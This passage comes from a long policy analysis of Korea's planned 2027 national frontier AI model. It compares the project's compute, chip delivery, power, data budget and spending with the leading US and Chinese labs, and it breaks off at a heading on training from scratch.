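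The compute this money buys is not enough to match the leading US laboratories. The Korean middle case falls short of the compute used to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Epoch AI has found that the compute used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year. If that pace has held since Grok 4, the largest runs in mid-2027 will take around 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 20 times the Korean middle case. Nobody outside the laboratories can confirm this, but Korea would still be behind unless the gap were far smaller than the trend suggests.

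Size only partly explains the Korean teams' weak scores in August, so the comparison with Kimi K2 is not a forecast of quality.

### The final run cannot have the whole cluster

All of these figures are based on using every GPU for one 100-day run. A developer also needs GPUs to test designs and data mixtures on small models, which help it predict how a large model will behave, and to restart runs that go wrong. After the main run, it needs them for reinforcement learning, generating artificial training data and testing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for such work rather than for the final runs of the models it released.

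If the final run gets a fifth of the cluster's first year, or 73 full days, the middle case falls to 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a tenth of the year, it falls to 1.4 × 10²⁶, and if a hosting company also took a third of the chips, to about 0.9 × 10²⁶. That is still 30 times Kimi K2's compute, but the margin over the latest Chinese models could be small or nonexistent. A newcomer will probably need more experiments than an experienced laboratory, which can reuse what it learned from its last model.

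### When the chips could arrive

Nvidia can certainly make 140 racks. Money Today (2026) reported that Microsoft received the first production racks in August. By 1 December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). At that rate, Korea's order is about four days' output. The difficulty is Korea's place in the queue, since the large cloud companies want the same machines.

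Under the 2026 contract, the ministry chose the contractors in June and planned to start Vera Rubin services in the first half of 2027, a wait of 7 to 12 months. Son reported for Digital Today that Bae told reporters in June that delivery seemed likely to slip a little, and that he would ask Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for priority. If the ministry orders the frontier project's racks in March 2027 and waits equally long, the cluster will open between October 2027 and March 2028. A 100-day run that began in October would end in January 2028, and months of further training and testing would remain.

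The developer can start work before the Vera Rubins arrive. The ministry plans to begin with 7,000 GPUs that the state already has and add 8,000 rented ones in the meantime, according to 장 (2026), in *과기정통부, 내년 AI 예산 85% 증액…9.4조 투입해 모델·산업·국민 AI 키운다*. Those 15,000 older chips would suit early experiments well, but they will be much less useful for a single large run if other users keep a share of them or if they are spread across many data centres.

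### Power and floor space

Estimates of the electricity needed differ by a factor of two. Nvidia's most efficient design fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into 100 megawatts, which implies 25 megawatts for Korea's 10,080. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs, or 44 megawatts in total. Japan is planning a national cluster of 27,500 Rubin GPUs with 140 megawatts, and at that ratio Korea would need 51 megawatts.

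Korea has only a few sites of this size. Naver's AI data centre in Sejong is due to start at 55 megawatts and grow to 200 by 2028, according to Nvidia (2026). The frontier cluster could use most of the initial 55 megawatts.

Bae said in June that AI data centres would have no power problem until 2030. He may be right about the national supply, but a cluster also needs a finished building with cooling and a grid connection. An industry source told 최 in July that such space was already short and finding room for a large new batch in 2027 would not be easy. Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn plan to sell ready-made containers with seven racks each, which might help. Korea would need 20 of them. Nvidia says they can cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days, but only once the site has been prepared.

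### What 800 billion won buys in data

The data budget is the more unusual part of the plan. It rises almost 27-fold, from 30 billion won in 2026 to 800 billion in 2027, as 장 reports. The ministry will buy about 1 trillion tokens at 0.8 won each, or roughly $600 per million. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, or about eight ordinary books.

One trillion tokens is too few for the whole training set. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each used about 15 times as many, the dense model in the middle case would need about 36 times as many, and Nvidia's example is 100 times as large. The developer will have to get the rest mostly from web pages, public code and other sources that cost little per token. Most laboratories already train mainly on ordinary text and save the best material for the later stages, when it has more influence on what the model can do.

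The price is far too high for ordinary web text and much too low for work that experts write from scratch. If a specialist earns $100 an hour and writes 1,000 tokens an hour, a million tokens cost $100,000. At that rate, the whole data budget would buy only 6 billion tokens, less than 1% of the planned amount.

A mix of expensive and cheaper data could explain the figure. For $100 million, the ministry could buy 1 billion tokens of expert work, such as hard problems with checked solutions. The other $500 million would buy the remaining 999 billion at about $500 per million tokens. That could cover licences for Korean books, news archives, scientific papers and company records, which foreign developers may lack. It could also cover recordings of programmers and office workers doing their jobs, which help train AI agents.

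The project could also use artificial data. An existing model can generate a million tokens for a few dollars, or tens of dollars if the model is expensive, so most of a $600 price could go towards checking the results. But the main US developers forbid customers from using their models' output to build competitors, and a national project that relied heavily on such output would struggle to call its model independent.

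The official descriptions leave these choices open. 서 describes building the data, while Nam describes purchasing it. If the money goes mainly to archives that happen to be for sale, the project could reach its trillion tokens and still lack the coding and reasoning data its model will need most.

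## What the leading US labs spend

How Korea's US$3.5 billion compares with the spending of a single US lab depends on which spending is counted. In 2024 OpenAI spent roughly $0.5 billion on the final training runs of the models it released, about $5 billion on all the computing behind its research, and $12.5 billion in total. The Korean budget is about seven times the first figure, 70% of the second, and just over a quarter of the third.

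### Four kinds of spending

The cost of a final training run, which produces the model a company releases, excludes earlier experiments and failed runs. R&D compute spending includes both, and the figures usually cover a whole year. A company's total compute bill is larger still because it also includes running finished models for customers.

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips and data centres. When a laboratory rents its computers, nearly all of this spending is done by the company that owns them, which may use the same data centres for web search, advertising and other customers.

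Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. It based this on press reports of OpenAI's total compute costs and its own estimates of what each model released between April 2024 and March 2025 cost to train at cloud prices. It did not count the trial runs that developers use to prepare for a large training run as final runs. OpenAI owned hardly any computers at the time, so its cloud bill covers nearly all the compute it used.

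A newer comparison by Epoch AI adds two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but still uses the 2024 data for OpenAI. It also finds that final training runs are a small share of spending. MiniMax's share for 2025 is about 12% without its Hailuo video models and around 20% with them, though these estimates are rough, and the 12% could be anywhere from 6% to 24%. The pattern therefore seems to hold at companies far smaller than OpenAI. A newcomer with $3.5 billion would probably spend only a few hundred million dollars of it on the run that produces its released model.

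### Turning a purchase into a yearly bill

Korea's budget is closest to capital expenditure, since 82% of it buys hardware. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly yearly or quarterly bills for rented computers. To compare the two, one can spread the purchase over the years in which the chips will be useful and add what it costs to run them:

yearly cost = purchase price ÷ useful life in years + yearly running costs

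The GPU budget is $2.87 billion, and running costs might add about $50 million a year. With a useful life of five years:

$2.87 billion ÷ 5 + $0.05 billion ≈ $0.62 billion a year

Large technology companies usually write off their servers over five or six years, and using six would lower the figure to $0.53 billion. But a lab near the frontier may want to replace its training chips sooner, and writing them off over three years would raise the figure to $1 billion. A private owner would also count interest, which at 8% a year would raise the five-year figure to about $0.77 billion. This calculation excludes the money for data and talent, about $0.6 billion, because R&D compute includes neither.

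This method slightly understates how much computing Korea can buy relative to OpenAI. OpenAI's rent has to cover the hardware owner's interest and profit, so a dollar spent on owning hardware should buy more computing than a dollar spent on renting it, although the ministry's high price per rack offsets some of that advantage. Dividing a US lab's yearly bill by the full $3.5 billion errs in Korea's favor, because it assumes Korea could spend the whole sum on computing in one year and find the same amount again for the next. The fair ratio lies somewhere between the results of the two methods.

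### OpenAI

The most reliable figures for OpenAI come from its audited accounts, which show that it spent $34 billion in 2025. The technology writer Ed Zitron (2026) saw the accounts and published their main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified them, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, relays the newspaper's own report of the same total.

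| Audited, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.7 | 13.1 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Research and development | 7.8 | 19.2 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Total costs | 12.5 | 34.0 |

OpenAI's research spending covers salaries and many other expenses as well as computing. Of the $19.2 billion for 2025, OpenAI paid $10.59 billion to Microsoft, then its main supplier of computing. Zitron believes this was most likely the cost of training models, which is a sensible interpretation, though the sum probably includes experiments too. It may also understate R&D compute, since it leaves out whatever OpenAI's researchers used from other cloud companies.

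The remaining $8.6 billion of research spending has to cover researchers' pay, data, and any computing from other suppliers. Korea's budget for data and talent is about a fourteenth of that amount.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount for 2025, according to Epoch AI. This figure includes the compute used to serve customers. It implies that OpenAI spent about $16.7 billion in 2025, which the company's accounts support, as they show that it paid Microsoft $17.2 billion that year for all purposes.

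Figures based on press reports are the least reliable, and one has already proved too low. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and cited a projection of about $9 billion for 2025. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft alone exceeded that projection by 18%.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divides the $50 billion. In 2025, 62% of what it paid Microsoft went to research. If the share is the same this year, OpenAI will spend about $31 billion on R&D compute. Serving users may well account for a larger share now. If spending were split evenly between the two, R&D compute would come to $25 billion, still about seven times the Korean budget.

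### Anthropic

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results to the filing on 2 November. The interim figures are unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), but they are the most recent that any leading lab has published about its computing. The quarterly figures below come from Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, which draws on the amended filing. First-quarter compute spending is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters.

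| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a multiple of 4.7 trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.0 |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.6 |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 2.8 |

Anthropic spends about $107 million a day on computers at the latest rate, which adds up to the cost of the entire Korean project every 33 days. These amounts include serving customers, which brings in the company's revenue, so they overstate what it spends on making models.

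The only figure for Anthropic's R&D compute is older and comes from the press. Epoch AI, using reporting by The Information, gives $4.1 billion for training in 2025 and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Anthropic was clearly among the world's best AI companies that year, yet it spent only about 17% more on R&D compute than Korea now plans to spend in total. This comparison is less encouraging for Korea than it looks, because Anthropic already had several years of research and an experienced staff, and it had funding to continue after spending the $4.1 billion.

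The same split cannot apply to 2026. In 2025, serving customers cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill. Serving must have become much cheaper relative to revenue, but no published figure shows by how much. If even a third of the third-quarter bill went to research, Anthropic spent $3.3 billion on R&D compute in three months.

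Anthropic paid extra to get some of its compute quickly. It bought $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term contracts, which it told investors cost significantly more than its long-term ones. These contracts, together with $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations, pushed the company into an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The short-term contracts alone cost over 40% more that quarter than Korea has budgeted for chips, data and talent combined.

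The largest number in Anthropic's filing is about $895.4 billion in signed contracts and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with payments running until 2045. About half is due before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year, and $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. The total is 255 times Korea's one-year budget, but this ratio is meaningless because it compares two decades of payments with one purchase. The $69.8 billion, which is 20 times the Korean sum, is a better guide to the near future, although it also includes computers for serving customers.

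Anthropic also plans to rely less on the companies it rents from. Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, partners will find the sites and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computers inside. The first of these leases will cost $125.2 billion over five years before interest, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). This moves the company closer to Korea's approach of holding dedicated machines for years, at about $25 billion a year.

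### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google, Meta and SpaceX train their own models in their own data centres, so capital expenditure is the usual measure of their effort. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital expenditure of $91.4 billion for 2025, and Meta reported $72.2 billion. These totals are upper limits on what the two companies could have invested in AI models that year, because they also include spending on Alphabet's web search, YouTube and cloud businesses and on Meta's social networks. Neither company publishes the share that goes to training.

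Adding Alphabet's capital expenditure to Anthropic's compute bill would overstate US spending on frontier AI, because it would count some of the same chips twice. Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to hosting by Google, so part of what Alphabet builds will train and run a competitor's models.

SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, developed the Grok models. Epoch AI ranks SpaceXAI as probably fifth among the frontier laboratories by computing capacity in late 2025, and thinks Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. Between May and October 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. Spread evenly from the middle of 2026, that is up to about $34 billion a year. This is income for SpaceX, not spending, but it shows that the laboratory that probably ranked fifth in 2025 can rent one customer computing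 worth up to nearly ten times Korea's US$3.5 billion budget every year.

### The same gap in gigawatts

Prices depend on who owns the chips and when they bought them, so electricity is a useful check. OpenAI has disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and 1.9 in 2025. The Korean cluster would need 25 to 51 megawatts, so OpenAI had 37 to 76 times as much power in 2025.

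Comparing power use exaggerates the difference in computing, because Korea's chips will be newer and do more with each watt. Epoch AI corrects for this by converting every chip into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU from 2022. It compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, where an H100 reaches just under 2 petaflops. A Rubin GPU reaches 17.5 petaflops and counts as almost nine H100s, so the Korean cluster would equal about 89,000 H100s.

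An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. If OpenAI had used only H100s, its 1.9 gigawatts would have run about 1.4 million of them, or 15 times the Korean cluster. Many of its chips were newer and more efficient, so the real multiple was probably higher.

However, the Korean cluster will not open before late 2027. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity by then, and Epoch AI uses 12 gigawatts as an example. With chips as efficient as the H100, that would provide nearly 100 times the Korean cluster's computing power. With chips as efficient as Korea's own, it would provide 235 to 480 times as much. OpenAI will use much of this capacity to serve its customers, and data centres often open late, but no plausible adjustment for these factors would bring Korea close to OpenAI. Ryu had good reason to call parity with the richest US companies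 unrealistic.

### Rising budgets and falling shares

The leading US labs only recently began spending this much. OpenAI's total research spending grew about two and a half times between 2024 and 2025, and its compute bill is on course to triple in 2026. Anthropic spent 4.3 times as much on compute in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same period of 2025. Epoch AI finds that both companies are growing their computing capacity faster than the industry as a whole. Any ratio of US to Korean spending based on 2025 or 2026 figures will probably be too low by the time a Korean developer starts work in March 2027.

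Another reason to expect R&D compute to keep growing is that when AI systems do more of the research, a lab with more chips in effect has more researchers. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in the amended filing that it may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If AI does more of the research, a lack of chips would slow both Korea's experiments and its supply of new ideas.

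The growth depends on investors and customers continuing to pay for it, and AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The cloud companies look exposed. In June, Epoch AI calculated in *The finances of AI* that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To keep building, they would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings, and lower share prices make borrowing and selling shares harder. In August, Epoch AI concluded in an analysis of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Both analyses predate the fall in share prices.

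Anthropic's main risk is that demand falls short. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's payments for computers are fixed for years, while its customers can leave. Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that yearly revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to justify the commitments. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. That is still very fast, but a few more slowdowns of that size would leave Anthropic with far more computers than its customers need.

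None of this is likely to reduce the budgets that matter for Korea's first year. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, twice what its contracts require it to pay over the following 12 months. In the first nine months of the year, its operations also brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used. If customers left, Anthropic would still have to pay for the computers that had served them, so it could give more of those computers to its researchers. A slump might therefore hurt its profits well before it slowed its model development.

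Even if the fall in shares forced US laboratories to halve their research budgets, OpenAI would still spend more than four times the whole Korean budget on R&D compute, based on the 2026 estimate. Korea might get its GPUs sooner and more cheaply. But the tax receipts behind its Future Response Fund come largely from a boom in memory chips, and much of the demand for those chips comes from the same US data centres. A slump deep enough to bring US laboratories' spending within Korea's reach would probably also take away the money Korea needs after 2027.

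### The ratios

The R&D compute rows below most closely match what Korea is paying for. The last column uses the Korean cluster's yearly cost of $0.62 billion and leaves out capital expenditure, which is not a yearly cost in the same sense.

| Company and period | Category and type of evidence | Amount | Multiple of 4.7 trillion won | Multiple of the cluster's yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | R&D compute, estimated | $5 billion | 1.4 | 8 |
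| OpenAI, 2025 | R&D payments to Microsoft, audited | $10.6 billion | 3.0 | 17 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | R&D compute, if its share is the same as in 2025 | $31 billion | 9 | 50 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | R&D compute, press-reported | $4.1 billion | 1.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | All compute, company-stated | $50 billion | 14 | 80 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 times four | All compute, unaudited filing | $39.5 billion | 11 | 63 |
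| Alphabet, 2025 | Capital expenditure, company-reported | $91.4 billion | 26 | – |
| Meta, 2025 | Capital expenditure, company-reported | $72.2 billion | 21 | – |

If Korea could spend its whole budget on computing at the rate at which OpenAI paid Microsoft for research in 2025, the money would last four months:

$3.5 billion ÷ ($10.59 billion ÷ 365 days) ≈ 121 days

At the rate estimated for 2026, it would last 41 days.

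## What the leading Chinese labs spend, and whether Korea could do the same

Some leading Chinese labs have spent less than Korea now plans to. Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, recorded about 8.1 billion yuan in research and development costs between 2022 and the middle of 2026. Korea's 4.7 trillion won is almost three times as much, about 23.3 billion yuan at the exchange rate 凤凰网 used in October. But DeepSeek raised more than four times the Korean sum in a single funding round this autumn.

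How much Korea needs therefore depends on which Chinese lab it wants to follow, and on when its model comes out.

### Z.ai and MiniMax

The best figures come from Z.ai and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish accounts. Z.ai's yearly figures below are from Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)*, which uses the company's legal name. Its half-year figure is from 杨 (2026), *智谱 2026 年上半年归母亏损 20.71 亿元，同比亏损收窄 12.1%*.

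| Z.ai's research and development | Million yuan | Share of 4.7 trillion won |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 84 | 0.4% |
| 2023 | 529 | 2% |
| 2024 | 2,195 | 9% |
| 2025 | 3,180 | 14% |
| January to June 2026 | 2,131 | 9% |
| Total | 8,119 | 35% |

These sums include salaries as well as computing. Z.ai spends about $0.63 billion a year on research at its early 2026 rate, roughly what the Korean cluster alone would cost per year if its chips last five years. Z.ai used that money to build GLM-5.3, which was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October.

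R&D compute is a closer match for what Korea is buying. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports from the stock-exchange filings that MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025, not counting hardware it owned. Those amounts are 4% and 6% of the Korean budget, or 23% and 35% of the Korean cluster's yearly cost.

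Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up about 23% of MiniMax's bill and 12% of Z.ai's, or roughly $30 million at each company for a whole year's models.

Capital expenditure is a poor way to compare these companies with Korea. Z.ai gets most of its computing from other firms, so its capital expenditure was only 74.7 million yuan ($11 million) in 2025, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company* (2026).

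### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known number in this debate is much smaller. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost $5.576 million, or 0.16% of what Korea plans to spend. The figure is a simple multiplication in the model's technical report:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5.576 million

| Stage of training V3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
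| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Training after the main run | 5,000 | $0.01 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them for a little under two months. According to the report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the machines. DeepSeek later put the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 at $294,000, again counting only the training run.

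The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs, and that the servers cost $1.6 billion and operating them cost $944 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that 50,000 such chips would cost about $1 billion. Much of the difference is because he counted only chips. DeepSeek has not confirmed that it had that many.

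The SemiAnalysis total of about $2.5 billion is 73% of the Korean budget, but it overstates the cost of V3 because the same machines also served the fund, DeepSeek's users and its other models. If V3's final run used 10% to 23% of R&D compute, as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the R&D compute behind V3 cost $25 million to $58 million, or under 2% of the Korean budget.

V3 is two years old, however, and nobody at the ministry wants to build a V3.

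### The bigger Chinese budgets

DeepSeek does not publish accounts, so its funding is the best guide to what it can spend next. It first took outside money in June 2026, raising over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). It sought more in October. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026) cites a Chinese newspaper report that the target had doubled to about 100 billion yuan, for training, computing and hiring. *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* (The Information) puts the round at nearly $16 billion and lists powerful state-backed institutions among the investors.

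Moonshot almost certainly spent less than 4.7 trillion won to develop Kimi K3, though only the company knows how much. At the end of 2025 its founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff that it held more than 10 billion yuan in cash, about 43% of the Korean budget. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that it raised over $2 billion in May. In July it raised another $3.5 billion, as much as the Korean state's whole contribution, after first seeking $1 billion to $2 billion (*China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars). The July round came too late to pay for K3, which Moonshot released the same month.

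Moonshot may soon have more money from a planned share sale. China Money Network reports that it aims to raise $3 billion, while Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, puts the figure at $5 billion.

Alibaba does not report what it spends on its Qwen models. In February 2025 it pledged at least 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud computing and AI infrastructure. The yearly average is over five times the Korean budget, but much of the money serves Alibaba's cloud customers.

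| Company and period | Category | Amount | Multiple of 4.7 trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | R&D compute | $141 million | 0.04 |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | R&D compute | $216 million | 0.06 |
| Z.ai, 2025 | All research and development | 3.2 billion yuan | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek, up to early 2025 | Servers and operation, estimated | $2.5 billion | 0.7 |
| Moonshot, July 2026 | Funding raised | $3.5 billion | 1.0 |
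| DeepSeek, June 2026 | Funding raised | $7.4 billion | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek, October 2026 | Funding raised | $16 billion | 4.6 |
| Alibaba, three years from 2025 | Capital expenditure, pledged | 380 billion yuan | 16 |

The funding in the lower rows covers several years, and some of it will pay for serving customers, so it does not measure what a model costs. It does suggest that the models of 2027 will cost considerably more than those of 2025. An analyst quoted by Global Times expects most leading Chinese models to have 5 to 8 trillion parameters next year, and a few to have around 10 trillion, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

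### Chips, where Korea has the advantage

The US restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but foreign investors are still largely free to fund Chinese labs, which Constantin sees as a gap in the policy. As a result, Korea's Chinese rivals can raise money more easily than they can buy advanced chips.

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, but it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's.

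Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (6 November 2026). Elon Musk said in 2025 that Colossus 2 would start with 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s. If it still has that many, Horinger has the equivalent of about 96,000 H100s, and the planned Korean cluster would nearly match it with about 89,000. If Colossus 2 has grown since, Horinger is larger than this and the Korean cluster would be further behind.

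Nvidia's software matters too. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. Still, training on Chinese hardware seems possible. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China examines whether that claim is plausible in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Z.ai says it runs finished models cheaply on 100,000 Chinese chips, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*.

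The export rules give Korea less of an advantage than they appear to, because Chinese labs also rent Nvidia chips abroad and, by some accounts, smuggle them. A White House official accused Moonshot, the lab Korea most wants to match, of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips. Washington could also relax the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

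### What a follower can copy

Chinese developers publish much of what they learn, so Korean engineers can read their papers and download their models to study them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far such copying can make up for a shortage of computing power, and gives two encouraging examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months. DeepSeek's R1 may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

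Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap in compute. The leaders can copy too, and by the time a follower finishes a three-month training run, the leaders have advanced further. This is a strong argument against Korea catching OpenAI, but it applies much less to Korea catching Z.ai, because Korea's cluster would be at least as large as Z.ai's.

Copying should also let a follower run fewer experiments and put more of its computing into final training runs. Denain and Wu found this effect at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. They draw no firm conclusion because their data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error. Korea should probably not count on needing fewer experiments than the Chinese labs did.

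### How much a delay saves

Better methods steadily reduce the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the most careful estimate. It compared over 200 models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that it fell fourfold a year, which is a halving every six months. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not how well they do useful work. Their data also end before reasoning models, which brought an unusually large gain, so the true rate today may well be faster.

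For a follower, the rule is:

compute needed = leader's compute × ½^(lag in months ÷ halving time in months)

Suppose a Chinese lab trains a model in 2027 with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly what a model with 10 trillion parameters would need to train on 100 trillion tokens. The table shows how much compute Korea would need to reach the same level 6 or 12 months later, and how long the training would take using the whole Korean cluster at its middle-case speed of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

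| Halving time | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 59 days | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 44 days |
| 8 months | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 47 days | 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 28 days |
| 5 months | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 34 days | 0.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 15 days |

Without any delay, the run would take 79 days. All of these run times fit into the cluster's first year and leave most of it for experiments. So if Ryu would accept a model 6 to 12 months behind China's best, Korea has enough chips to train even a model much larger than Kimi K3.

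By the same arithmetic, if the largest US run in mid-2027 takes 10²⁸ FLOP, matching it a year later would still take 3.5 × 10²⁷, about 13 times what the Korean cluster could do with a fifth of its first year. Training methods would need almost three and a half years of improvement before the cluster could match the US run with that share of its time.

A lag also gives Korea only a one-time saving in compute. Compute for the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a lab that stays 12 months behind has to increase its own training compute just as fast. If Chinese labs keep roughly to that pace, the run that took Korea 28 days would be followed a year later by one that takes 125 days on the same cluster, and then by one that takes a year and a half. Chinese growth may be slower because of the chip shortage, but even at half the speed, Korea would have to expand the cluster by its third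 year, and no official has announced any funding for that.

### Distillation

Labs that are behind can also learn from a stronger model by training on its outputs, which developers call distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic had already accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude.

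*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July. They have a point, since US companies routinely distil their own large models into small ones. The American complaint is that the Chinese used the outputs of US models, which can breach a developer's terms, but distillation is not in itself illegal.

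A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The technical evidence favours the second view, though not by much. Epoch AI thinks distillation may let a lab reach broad, near-frontier ability with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. DeepSeek's own experiments show that distillation works less well on smaller models. It distilled R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, into smaller Qwen models. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 72%, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 34%.

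MiniMax's accounts also suggest that copying another model's answers does not remove the need for many experiments. The company ran what Anthropic described as a large distillation campaign, yet it still spent over three quarters of its R&D compute on something other than final runs.

Korea could take this shortcut lawfully. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows others to train on its outputs, and a Korean lab can run such a model on its own machines. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have drawn 100 billion tokens of text from Claude. At $3 to $30 per million tokens, generating that much would cost between $300,000 and $3 million, a tiny part of Korea's data budget. But a model trained mainly on the outputs of China's open models will tend to stay behind them. That would be acceptable under Ryu's goal but not under Bae's.

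### Does the model have to be trained from scratch?

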